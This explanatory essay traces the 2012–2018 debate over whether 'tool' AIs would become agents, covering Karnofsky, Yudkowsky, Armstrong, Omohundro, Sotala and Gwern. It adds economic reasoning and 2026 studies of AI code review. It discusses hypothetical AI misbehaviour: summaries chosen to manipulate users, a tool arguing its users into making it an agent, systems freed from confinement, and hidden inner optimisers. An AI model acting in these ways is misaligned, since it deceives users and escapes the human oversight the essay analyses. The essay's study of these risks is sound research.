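# Why Tool AIs Were Expected to Become Agents: The Argument from 2013 to 2018

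## What "tool AI" meant and how the argument stood in 2012

Tool AI is a proposed form of advanced artificial intelligence that works out and displays answers or plans but leaves every action to a person. An agent AI chooses actions and carries them out itself. A route planner that shows a driver the way is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that people could build even very powerful AI as a tool, and that this would be much safer than building an agent.

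Between 2013 and 2018, several writers on the risks of AI argued that such tools would become agents. Businesses and armies gain by taking slow humans out of decisions. Systems that can act may learn better than those that cannot. A powerful planner may need so much internal search that it starts to behave like an agent. Users can also connect a tool to other software that carries out its recommendations. Other researchers disputed some or all of this, arguing that very capable AI could be a collection of limited services or have no goals of its own.

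People in this debate used several related terms loosely. An oracle AI only answers questions, whether or not it has goals of its own. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve or perform each action that a system proposes. A tool always has a human in the loop, and so does an agent that must wait for approval before it acts. A system is goal-directed when it chooses its behaviour to bring about some outcome in the world. A system can act without being goal-directed. For example, a script that restarts a crashed server acts on its own, but nobody would call it goal-directed in any strong sense.

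### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky came to the idea while deciding whether GiveWell should recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected such a machine to have a utility function, a score over possible outcomes that the machine tries to maximize. Since the machine would be powerful enough to reshape the world, the Institute thought it crucial to give it a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably compatible with what humans want.

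In May and June 2011 Karnofsky discussed this, by phone and then by email, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute. Karnofsky reasoned that if a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, its programmers can have it report the calculation and stop there. In their edited exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he sketched the design in a few lines of pseudocode. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of each action on a list from a fixed body of data, and scores the outcomes. It then reports the best action through an interface like the one in Google Maps, with predictions for different times and conditions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn answered that this was the step that worried him. He suspected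 that the "Google Maps AGI", as they called it, was either a narrow system, safe only because it fell short of humans in some crucial respect, or a full oracle that looked safe because they kept imagining it working on narrow problems.

The public version came a year later. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) started its argument from Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one in a form that a driver can easily read. A driver who dislikes the route can change some settings and get another. One could fit a utility function to this behaviour, as to any behaviour, but no single quantity drives the program, so nothing would lead it to trick anybody. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way, including specialised AI such as Siri and the chess program Rybka. Even Watson, the IBM system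 that answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well display its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

He reduced the distinction to two short instruction sets.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Work out which action A gives the highest value of some parameter P, using the data D already in hand | Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, which other actions also score well |
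| Agent | The same | Carry out A |

The tool and agent versions differ in step 2. Where programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the second one either way, and Karnofsky believed that most or all modern software allowed this. Turning a tool into an agent is equally easy, which his critics would use against him. In the tool version, step 1 computes an action and step 2 describes the result, so neither is an instruction to maximise P in the world. Karnofsky wrote that it is a category error to say that such a program "wants" a high P.

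Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from the two kinds of oracle that the Institute had discussed. One was a dangerous machine with its own goals, which its keepers hoped to confine. The other was a machine carefully designed to want to answer helpfully, which he thought would be about as hard to build as a Friendly AI. He argued that a tool needs neither confinement nor good motives, because it has no motives at all.

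Besides arguing that tools were possible, he wrote that tool mode "ought to be our default picture" of AGI, since software already ran that way and kept getting more capable. He also had an intuition, in which he was not highly confident, that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them, and that both steps are distinct from executing anything. He valued tools partly because they allowed experiments. People could inspect a utility function's consequences before anyone put it into an agent. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, so he put the probability of disaster above 90 percent if the Institute switched on an agent that it had proved Friendly to its own satisfaction.

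In 2011 he had told Tallinn that the machine he was describing would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and that he feared someone would use it to take over the world. He claimed only that a tool would be safe, where an agent would not, if its user meant well and accepted checks from other people.

Supporters of the Institute had already put objections to him, and his answers vary in strength. Some expected AGI to arise from a program rewriting its own code, which they thought must produce an agent. He replied that a tool could take part in this process for a set number of rounds and then stop, yielding a better tool. Others pointed out that a system may need to gather data before it can score options, and that gathering data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool would work with the data it was given, perhaps with a few simple and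 safe ways of fetching more, and could otherwise recommend data collection to its user like any other plan. People could stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that the review was unnecessary.

The remaining objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky barely contested this prediction. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to do this would also ignore the Institute's theory of Friendliness, so the right response was security against such people. This may be a fair criticism of the Institute, but it does not refute the prediction. Tallinn had made a similar prediction in 2011, that groups with competing systems would feel enormous pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for human input. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it not very relevant, since the first unscrupulous owner of such a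 machine would probably win outright.

It bothered him that the Institute had written almost nothing on the subject. Its supporters often referred him to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, but that paper defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting, and so assumed the point in dispute. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, reviewed a draft and listed the tool objection among those he thought were mistaken but the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

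### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, answered in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He left open whether a tool might turn out to be the best design, but objected that Karnofsky's description sounds simple only because it is in English. People already know what showing and understanding involve, so "show the user a plan" is a short phrase for them. A programmer has to replace it with something like "choose, among possible explanations, the one that brings the user's beliefs closest to the facts", which is an instruction to optimise something about a human mind.

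He went through the 2011 pseudocode and found four components that nobody knew how to build: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world well enough to predict consequences, finding a good plan without examining every possible one, and explaining the result. Karnofsky had treated only the prediction as new.

Karnofsky's pseudocode loops over all possible actions, which no real program could do for an open-ended problem. Route finders use shortcuts, and the faster ones don't guarantee the best route. Yudkowsky's other example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but researchers needed about fifteen years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. For harder questions, then, a machine's answer depends partly on the scoring rule and partly on which answers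 its search method reaches easily, so a user who checks the scoring rule has checked only some of what shaped the plan.

Explaining the result is no easier. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence because it will yield a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify even that the protein folds as predicted. Yudkowsky supposed that after a dozen answers users could not check, the designers would add a requirement that plans be understandable. He borrowed an example from a reader to show what could then go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that he will almost certainly die of it soon. He kills himself. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction that he would die was accurate. If the designers reward good outcomes instead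 of accurate beliefs, the machine may tell users falsehoods that lead them to do what it scores as good. If they reward happiness, it may steer users towards drugs.

The patient's story assumes that the machine picks its words for their effect on the listener, which Karnofsky had not assumed. In his two-line version, the machine scores the action and writes the summary afterwards. Yudkowsky's more general point doesn't depend on that assumption. Somebody has to specify what a good summary is, and "summarise in a user-friendly manner" does not specify it.

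Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that practically all software can, and usually does, run as a tool. He gave many counterexamples. A computer reallocates memory without asking its owner, a car adjusts its fuel mixture and applies stability control without a prompt, factory robots move without first suggesting the motion to a worker, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overlook such software because they notice the small part that interacts with them. In his view, whether to consult a human depends on whether the advice is worth the time and effort, and more often than not it isn't. Even where people and machines cooperated, as in some automated theorem proving, the human might suggest the route and the machine follow it.

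These examples are consistent with Karnofsky's claim that software can work as a tool, but they seriously weaken his claim that it usually does. A car maker could have built stability control that only displayed its recommendations, but it would have been useless. This matters because Karnofsky had inferred from ordinary software what AGI would look like by default.

The safety of a tool depends on what people gain by having a plan pass through a human who can refuse it. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply that he had thought about how to describe this gain precisely and had not made much progress. He also concluded that designing a safe planner calls for nearly the same specialists as designing a safe agent. He argued that the Institute's silence on tool AI was no sign of negligence, because the idea had not struck John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or other founders of the field as the obvious solution.

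### Armstrong on the summary

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, explored the explaining step further than Yudkowsky did. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he imagined a superintelligent machine asked to prevent human suffering. It finds two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would list both and its users would pick the second.

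Armstrong then made this attractive picture of a tool more realistic. The list of plans would be very long, with endless variants of killing and lobotomising people, and the good plans might not appear on it. He granted that even this would be useful, since engineers could revise the system and ask again. The deeper problem is that an efficient plan would consist of steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, or more likely a sequence of commands to type, and none of them would say "kill all humans". Users would depend entirely on the machine's summaries to choose between such plans, and Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise "is nearly the entirety of the problem".

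If the designers define a good summary as one that people in the future would agree was good, a plan to lobotomise everyone, labelled "cure all humans", may score very well, because the people left afterwards would agree to anything. If they look for an objective standard instead, the summaries will omit whatever they forget to include in it, such as human autonomy. The designers cannot fix this by having the tool print several summaries and picking the best, because they do not know what is being summarised. They can train the tool on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong thought better than a free agent but still a weak safeguard. The designers would have to specify criteria for a good summary instead of a Friendly utility function, and that would be just as difficult.

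Armstrong found one real difference between tools and agents. An agent could start on a plan to murder people one at a time. A tool's users would stop after the first deaths, so the plan would fail, and a tool that scores plans by their success would not propose it. He concluded that the remaining plans are the ones people would not want to stop until it was too late. He judged tools slightly safer than free agents, "but not by much", and preferred to work on oracles.

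In the comments under Armstrong's post, some readers objected that he assumed a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow, though many existing systems stored their knowledge in a form people could read. Others answered that anything more powerful than the simplest classifiers was already opaque. Commenters also disagreed about P, the measure the machine uses to score plans. One held that a tool only reports which plans would give a high P and does not choose its output to bring one about. Another replied that this holds as long as P leaves out how the operators will react to the report, but that once P includes their reaction, the machine is choosing words for their effects.

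Much of Armstrong's pessimism depends on that condition. Designers who keep the reader's reaction out of the score remove at least that source of pressure towards seductive plans, but they don't ensure that the summary mentions what matters. Google Maps avoids this problem because everyone knows in advance that drivers care about distance, time and perhaps tolls. No such short list exists for a plan that affects a whole society, so an accurate summary can still omit the disastrous part.

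### The texts that followed

The 2012 exchange was mostly about whether a tool AI would be safe. It touched only briefly on whether people would keep using a tool if they could have an agent instead, a question many of the later texts discuss.

Omohundro returned to the subject with a paper on autonomous technology. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for controlling AGI, and Sotala later wrote a book chapter on ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tools in his book *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace covered section by section in an online reading group. *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) extended Armstrong's earlier post. Yudkowsky wrote about "optimization daemons", his name for unwanted optimisers that arise inside a larger search. The longest treatment, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the pseudonymous essayist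 Gwern Branwen, combined the economic argument with one about learning. Four authors supplied most of the material for replies: Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, who both worked on making AI systems do what people intend; Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI; and Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Date | Author | Venue | Claim it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (preprint), 2014 (article) | Omohundro | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | Military and economic pressure for fast decisions favours autonomous systems |
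| 2013 (report), December 2014 (journal) | Sotala and Yampolskiy | MIRI technical report; *Physica Scripta* | Owners of a confined system have reasons to give it more freedom |
| 2014 | Bostrom | *Superintelligence* (book) | Strong search inside a tool can produce agent-like plans |
| 4 July 2014 | Armstrong | LessWrong, a discussion forum | For almost any goal, a tool's best plan is to have its users turn it into an agent |
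| 2014 | Christiano | Blog post | A system could choose actions by how far its overseer would approve of them |
| December 2014 | Etzioni | Online magazine article | Intelligence and autonomy are different things |
| 30 December 2014 | Grace | LessWrong reading group | A tool might select descriptions for accuracy, without regard to their effects |
| 2016, with later revisions | Gwern | Personal website | Systems that can act also learn and infer better |
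| About 2016 | Yudkowsky | Arbital, an online reference site | A strong search can produce an optimiser with aims of its own |
| 2018 | Sotala | Chapter in an edited book | AI systems could gain the freedom to act by many separate routes |
| December 2018 to January 2019 | Shah | Alignment Forum | Great capability does not by itself imply goal-directed behaviour |
| January 2019 | Drexler | Future of Humanity Institute technical report | Bounded services could together supply general capability without a single agent |

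Karnofsky, Bostrom and Gwern meant different things by "tool", so an objection to one sense may not apply to another. Karnofsky meant a system that displays its results and leaves a person to act on them. Bostrom meant software that its makers did not design for goal-directed behaviour. Gwern meant AI limited to pure computation, which learns from data that others have collected and maps inputs to outputs, as an image classifier does. Gwern's argument that acting improves learning applies most directly to a system with a fixed stock of data. It has less force against Karnofsky's tool, which may ask its user for more data and, with experience, fetch some of it unaided.

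Gwern's essay must also be used with care as a record of what people argued before 2019, because Gwern kept revising it. The *Bibliography* of a Gwern newsletter lists the essay, under its present title, beside the monthly news pages for 2016, so the first version probably dates from that year. The live text includes much later material. It cites a May 2019 talk on YouTube's recommendation system as a case of an agent replacing a tool, describes 2019 Pentagon papers on autonomous weapons, remarks on how well the language model GPT-3 could imitate agents, and discusses how hard it is to get good human ratings for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Its reading list includes Drexler's 2019 report, and some of the research it cites on learned computer design dates from as late as 2022. It also dates Karnofsky's essay to May 2013, which is a year too late, since the post itself has an update from September 2012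 that points to replies by Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky.

The sections on economic advantage and on learning cite many works from 2015 to 2018, so they are the best guide to what Gwern argued in those years. A passage that cites nothing from after 2018 could still have been added later.

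## Commercial and military reasons to remove the human from the loop

In 2012 Karnofsky accepted that some people would build agents to get ahead of rivals, and he pictured those people as reckless. Later writers thought ordinary firms and armies would do the same, because a person who approves each action takes time, draws a salary and makes mistakes. If a competitor can get better results without that person, a tool will lose its users to agents even if it is perfectly safe. Much of this prediction can be checked against what trading floors, weapons programmes and offices buy and deploy.

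### Speed, copying and weapons

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, began his argument with speed. Most systems at the time did only what programmers had specified in advance, and anything new required a person in the loop, so new actions happened no faster than people could think. That is fast enough for many businesses. But in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within milliseconds, the slower firm loses the deal, and some bidders in online auctions win by bidding in the last moments. Omohundro expected more such businesses to appear, and their owners would have a reason to take people out of the decision.

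Omohundro thought the pressure was strongest in war. If Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, reacts too slowly, people on the ground may die. Cyber defenders also have to detect and respond to intrusions quickly. Omohundro cited a 2010 US Air Force report, which predicted that humans would be the weakest link in many systems by 2030, and a 2011 Defense Department report on unmanned ground vehicles. Slides from his company, Self-Aware Systems (2014), quote the 2011 report as describing supervised autonomy as the current aim, with "an ultimate goal of full autonomy". Plans are weaker evidence than weapons in service, but these reports show that armed forces wanted to remove the operator long before anyone had a capable general AI.

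Autonomous systems are also cheap to copy. Omohundro described a proposal for a program that runs a small web business by itself. It rents out storage or computing power, takes payment in bitcoin, and hires people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, for tasks only a person can do. Once one copy makes money, the owner can start a thousand more at little cost, whereas a thousand businesses that each need a human manager would need a thousand managers. This reason for autonomy applies to slow businesses as well as fast ones, and the program need not outperform a person as long as another copy costs less than another employee.

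Omohundro expected these pressures and the growth of computing power to produce very powerful autonomous systems within about a decade. The journal article from which he took the post, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), proposes building such systems in stages, with high confidence in their safety at each stage, and describes limited systems that designers could prove safe.

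### Why narrow automation might not be enough

A trading program acts alone but does only one thing, so it doesn't contradict Karnofsky's picture of general AI as a tool. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom explains why the economy would want general systems. He thought the economy contains too many different tasks for programmers to write a special program for each. Even if they could, some tasks would change and new ones would appear before they finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself, and discover tasks that need doing, would have a great advantage. It would have to learn, reason and plan across many domains, which Bostrom considered general intelligence. He singled out software development, noting that automating it would be enormously useful and could also let a system improve itself rapidly.

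Bostrom's passage is a better argument for generality than for autonomy, because a general system could learn any task its users set, print its answer and wait. (Drexler later disputed the need for generality too, arguing that many bounded services could cover the range of tasks.) Katja Grace's reading-group note of December 2014 bears more directly on autonomy. She observed that a tool keeps a person as a component in all goal-directed behaviour, and that if people are slow and rare compared with AI, there may be strong pressure to automate their part as well. Rarity matters separately from speed, because a company that runs ten thousand copies of a general tool has to find enough people to read all their advice.

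Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, explained how narrow automation can increase the demand for general systems. Narrow AI often needs major changes or a complete redesign for each new task, which makes replacing workers expensive. Firms still automate wherever a machine does the job nearly as well for less money. The remaining work requires adaptability and makes up a growing share of the economy. An AI that could learn such work without re-engineering would therefore become more valuable with each round of automation.

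They then predicted that an oracle's owners would be tempted to turn it into an agent. Their main example was finance. Even long-term investors benefit from acting before their competitors, and market prices already reflect many sources of knowledge. A trading program therefore improves both when it gets faster and when it can take in more kinds of information. They expected traders to quickly adopt most advances towards general AI, leaving people little chance to vet the decisions.

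Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a planned military move from humans in the loop to humans "on the loop", who supervise and step in if something goes wrong. In some missile defence systems, the operator already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy called these systems automatic rather than truly autonomous, since the systems follow pre-programmed sequences in a structured setting. They used them to show how little oversight remains when decisions must be made quickly.

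They concluded from such cases that autonomous systems would increasingly dominate any broad domain that combines high stakes, adversaries and a need to act quickly. They thought corporate management, fraud detection and warfare could plausibly use all the intelligence available. This rule is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the whole economy. A hospital that takes an hour longer over a diagnosis doesn't lose the patient to a faster rival, so the pressure to remove the human there has to come from costs.

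Some people might release an AI for reasons unrelated to competition. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention designers who think that advanced minds deserve freedom, and a person close to death, who could rationally free a dangerous system if it offered even a small chance of survival. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala 2018), a summary of his book chapter, lists five motives for voluntary release: economic benefit or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical or philosophical views, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation. Sotala adds that an AI might stay formally confined and still run a company because nobody dares to go against its advice.

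"Disjunctive" in Sotala's title means any one of these routes is enough. This helps answer the objection that AI catastrophe stories depend on long chains of unlikely events. It also means a rule against commercial agents would leave several routes open. But listing the routes doesn't establish how probable each one is, and these writers offered the most evidence for commercial pressure.

In extracts from the chapter that Sotala posted online, he distinguishes two ways in which owners hand over control. They can widen the powers of a system they already have, or upgrade it so that it can do things people used to do. The two often blend, and no one ever has to decide to build an agent. He also reports three reasons that the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave in 2016 for governments to want weapons without remote operators:

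- Remotely piloted drones need a lot of communications bandwidth, which limits how many can fly at once, and an enemy can jam the link. A submarine that must keep silent before and during combat cannot have a remote operator at all.
- Air combat already strains the human nervous system, so further gains in speed may require removing the pilot.
- Routine drone flying is monotonous, which causes accidents, and the operators' training and pay are a major expense.

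Only the second of these is about reaction time. An army could want autonomous weapons even if its operators thought as fast as computers.

### How much a slow step costs

Gwern used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show how one slow step limits a whole process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part engineers improve, and s is how many times faster they make it. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision a trading program makes. Engineers can speed up only the other half, so p is 0.5. As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/0.5 = 2. The firm therefore can't decide more than twice as fast as it does now while the overseer remains.

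The same formula gives the benefit of removing a step altogether. If a step takes 10 percent of the time, cutting it to nothing yields 1/0.9, or about 11 percent more output. (Gwern wrote "no more than 10%", which is slightly too low.)

Removing a person who takes up a tenth of the time may not be worth the trouble, but the benefit grows as the machine improves. Suppose that a program spends ten minutes preparing a decision and a person spends ten minutes checking it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If the program later becomes ten times faster, the whole process takes eleven minutes, ten of them human, and removing the person makes it eleven times faster. The same ten minutes of checking now holds back far more output. This is why Gwern expected the pressure to remove people to grow with the quality of the AI, until firms would accept a replacement that is worse than a human in many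 respects but faster or cheaper.

Amdahl's law applies to steps done in sequence, so a human step is most limiting where the delay in a single decision matters. Adding overseers cannot speed up a single trade or missile interception. Where only the total volume of work matters, a firm can hire more checkers to work in parallel, and must then decide whether the checking is worth their wages.

Whether a firm profits from removing the human depends on how much an error costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each correct decision earns the firm $10. With a person checking, the firm makes 10 decisions an hour and gets 1 percent of them wrong. Without the person, it makes 100 an hour and gets 5 percent wrong. The table shows its hourly profit for three different losses per error.

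| Loss per wrong decision | Person checks each decision | System acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $97 | $850 |
| $150 | $84 | $200 |
| $500 | $49 | −$1,550 |

When errors are cheap, the careless autonomous system earns almost nine times as much as the alternative. The two earn the same when a wrong decision costs about $174, and the autonomous system loses money when it costs more than $190.

Rare disasters are harder to handle because a firm may not anticipate them. If wrong decisions usually cost $20 but one decision in 100,000 costs $10 million, the disasters cost an average of $100 per decision, far more than the $8.50 the autonomous system otherwise earns. But at 100 decisions an hour, a disaster happens only once every 1,000 hours on average. The firm may earn $850 an hour for weeks and conclude that removing the checker was a good idea. Competitors who copy it will have the same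 evidence.

Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Gwern was not surprised, arguing that a high-frequency trading firm could not keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so when something goes wrong, it is hard for anyone to understand the problem and intervene before the losses mount.

Removing the person sometimes improves accuracy as well as speed, because the person is less reliable than the machine. Gwern suggested that this may be true of airline pilots, since human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents. Accident records are weak evidence for this, because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

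### Advanced chess and data-centre cooling

Chess is a cleaner test because every game has a result. In "advanced chess", two people compete, each with the help of a computer. Gwern describes how the division of labour changed. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for tactical blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, the program did most of the play, but the humans, who no longer had to be grandmasters, still contributed a good deal by choosing among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. The human role then shrank to preparing opening moves before the game.

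Gwern gives no match statistics for this history, so the date is approximate. The history is still instructive because the human partner helped for years and then began to hurt the team's play without getting any worse. Unlike most work, chess has fixed rules and an undisputed definition of winning, so a human adds nothing by understanding what the game is for. Humans may remain useful for longer in work where the hard part is figuring out what somebody wants, as with Karnofsky's tool and its user.

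The system that controls cooling in Google's data centres is a well-documented case of a tool that became an agent. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported on a version that only recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Its researchers had trained neural networks on historical readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures, power and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a building would use energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. In tests on a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

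Two years later the system controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explained that the idea came from the operators. They had learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Every five minutes, the new version takes a snapshot of the sensors, chooses the actions that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and sends them to the data centre, where a local control system checks them again before carrying them out.

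The human step was removed because it was tedious and the people doing it asked for the change. This fits a point Gwern makes about all tools. He wrote that people want to reach their destination without driving, and that nobody wants good directions for their own sake. Speed in Omohundro's sense played little part, since a five-minute cycle leaves a person time to read a recommendation.

The energy figures do not show that the autonomous system saved more than an advisory one. Gamble and Gao report that it began 12 percent better than the historical baseline and reached about 30 percent after nine months. They measure energy used per unit of cooling delivered, so their result is not directly comparable with the 40 percent figure from 2016. They attribute the improvement to additional data, which might have helped an advisory system as well. They had also restricted the autonomous system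 to a narrower operating range for safety, accepting smaller savings as a result.

Google kept much of the human control that Karnofsky wanted. Operators set the boundaries and can switch the system off at any time, and the software discards actions in which it has low confidence. Google's staff moved from approving each action to supervising the system, much like the soldiers "on the loop" whom Sotala and Yampolskiy described. The system is an agent with one narrow job, and nothing in this case suggests that commercial pressure pushed Google towards a less restricted one.

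### Liability, regulation and agreements not to build agents

Gwern conceded that laws, fear of rare disasters and worry about correlated failures, such as an enemy hacking a whole fleet of drones, may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He answered that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. That is true, but it weakens the prediction considerably, since the resistance can last just as long.

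Liability affects the loss column in the table above. If courts make a firm pay for all the harm its system does, the firm has good reason to keep a person checking wherever errors are expensive. If the harm falls on others, the firm counts too small a loss, and autonomy looks profitable when it isn't. Sotala's chapter describes a way to arrange this under US law. A person can register a limited liability company, sign an agreement that the company will act as an AI system determines, and withdraw. Somebody could set up several such companies and risk only the small amount of money put into each. The chapter also notes that large, established companies have more to lose from a malfunction than startups do, so startups may adopt autonomous systems first and force the others to follow.

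Sotala and Yampolskiy did not expect regulation to solve the problem soon. They noted existing calls to regulate high-frequency trading, but wrote that legislation tends to lag behind technology and that rules for applications would probably not reach basic research. Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, an essay on trading algorithms as a model for future AI, describes rules that financial markets did adopt, including circuit breakers, which halt trading in an emergency, and reporting requirements for large traders. The essay suggests that these could develop into a power to cut AI systems off from the outside world and a requirement to license them. In markets, such rules limited the damage that fast programs could do but left them running. Similar rules may make autonomous systems easier to accept by reducing the harm from their worst errors.

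One objection to the competitive argument is that society could agree not to build agents, even if they would outcompete tools. Steve Byrnes, in a LessWrong post answering Gwern's essay, argued that the competitive argument favours oracles. However capable a safe system becomes, somebody will always be able to build a more powerful and less safe one, so humanity has to solve the coordination problem eventually, and he thought the oracle stage was a good place to do it. The rule that an AGI may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it, whereas a rule allowing sufficiently cautious agents would be blurry and hard to enforce. Oracles would also be technically harder to misuse, since a rogue employee could more easily remove the restraints from a finished agent than turn an oracle into an agent. If an oracle was too weak, people could use its advice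 to build a better one.

Byrnes assumed that researchers could make an oracle safe. He would have let narrow robots and automated systems continue, though he was unsure where to draw the line. He had low confidence in the argument and later added that it no longer reflects his thinking.

Sotala replied in the comments that the difficulty was drawing the line between narrow and general AI. He argued that a company that had profited from every upgrade to its AI for years would insist the system was still narrow if told that the next upgrade would produce a general intelligence, especially if a competitor was about to make the same upgrade. He quoted Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who had argued in 2012 that no government would ban the useful narrow AI of the time, and that specialists had no rigorous test to separate it from early forms of general AI. They asked how anyone would stop a hedge fund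 programmer from replacing an approved statistical method with a better one.

The reply is a weaker objection to Byrnes's rule than to a ban on general AI, because an auditor can see whether a system sends orders to a stock exchange or only displays them without deciding how intelligent it is. But enforcing that distinction would deny general systems the direct control that made the cooling system attractive, and traders and armies would object much more strongly than data-centre operators. Byrnes showed that there is a line people could agree on, but not that they would agree on it.

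### Software teams in 2026

By 2026, programmers used AI enough for researchers to test the claim that humans become the bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that AI should double productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they enter the shared code. The study used records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose use did not change as the comparison group.

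Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using the tools and then kept growing with use. The company came close to its target in April 2026, after ten months. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

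This is close to what Gwern predicted. Machines sped up one step, the human step after it became the constraint, and the company moved much of that step to machines as well. The rates at which developers reversed changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat, so the company saw no obvious harm. But those rates count only faults noticed during the study, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The company also set no limits on spending for AI tools, and developers decided when to adopt them. He and colleagues therefore regard the effects as an upper bound for the industry and are unsure of their exact size.

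Handing review to AI may not remove the constraint. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, nearly all of whom had some experience with AI review, and tested whether those who used AI for review, or saw its comments, reported less difficulty with the volume of code. The results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates that difficulty. Interviews suggested that teams with too much to review turn to AI because of the volume. If so, the correlation would understate the benefit of AI review.

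Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains further, from writing code to releasing software. They combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which finishes a line as the programmer types; interactive agents, which work in conversation with the programmer; and autonomous agents. The cumulative increase in commits, the individual saved changes to a program, was 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent once interactive agents were added, and 180 percent with autonomous agents. Agents thus increased coding activity much more than autocomplete had, but the gains were smaller for finished products. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, gives the result as 50 percent more projects and only 30 percent more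 releases.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the work was coding. If 180 percent more commits means that coding went 2.8 times as fast, and 30 percent more releases means that the whole process went 1.3 times as fast, then coding made up about 36 percent of the work behind a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent. Commits are a crude measure of work, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that the tools had not yet reached a large part of the job.

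Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, they cannot replace each other at all, and above one they are good substitutes. A value of 0.25 means that firms still needed people's work alongside the AI's, and cheap AI effort could replace little of it.

This arguably supports Gwern's argument, since every remaining human step is now worth more to automate. It also shows that firms had not yet managed to automate those steps, despite the reward for doing so. Part of the limit was outside the firms. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Even a company that removes every person from its own process still depends on customers, whose time is limited.

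Adoption was uneven too. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, while 20 percent had adopted agents that write and run analysis code by themselves. The gap fits the incentive argument, since academic researchers compete less on speed than traders do, but agents were also newer and harder to use.

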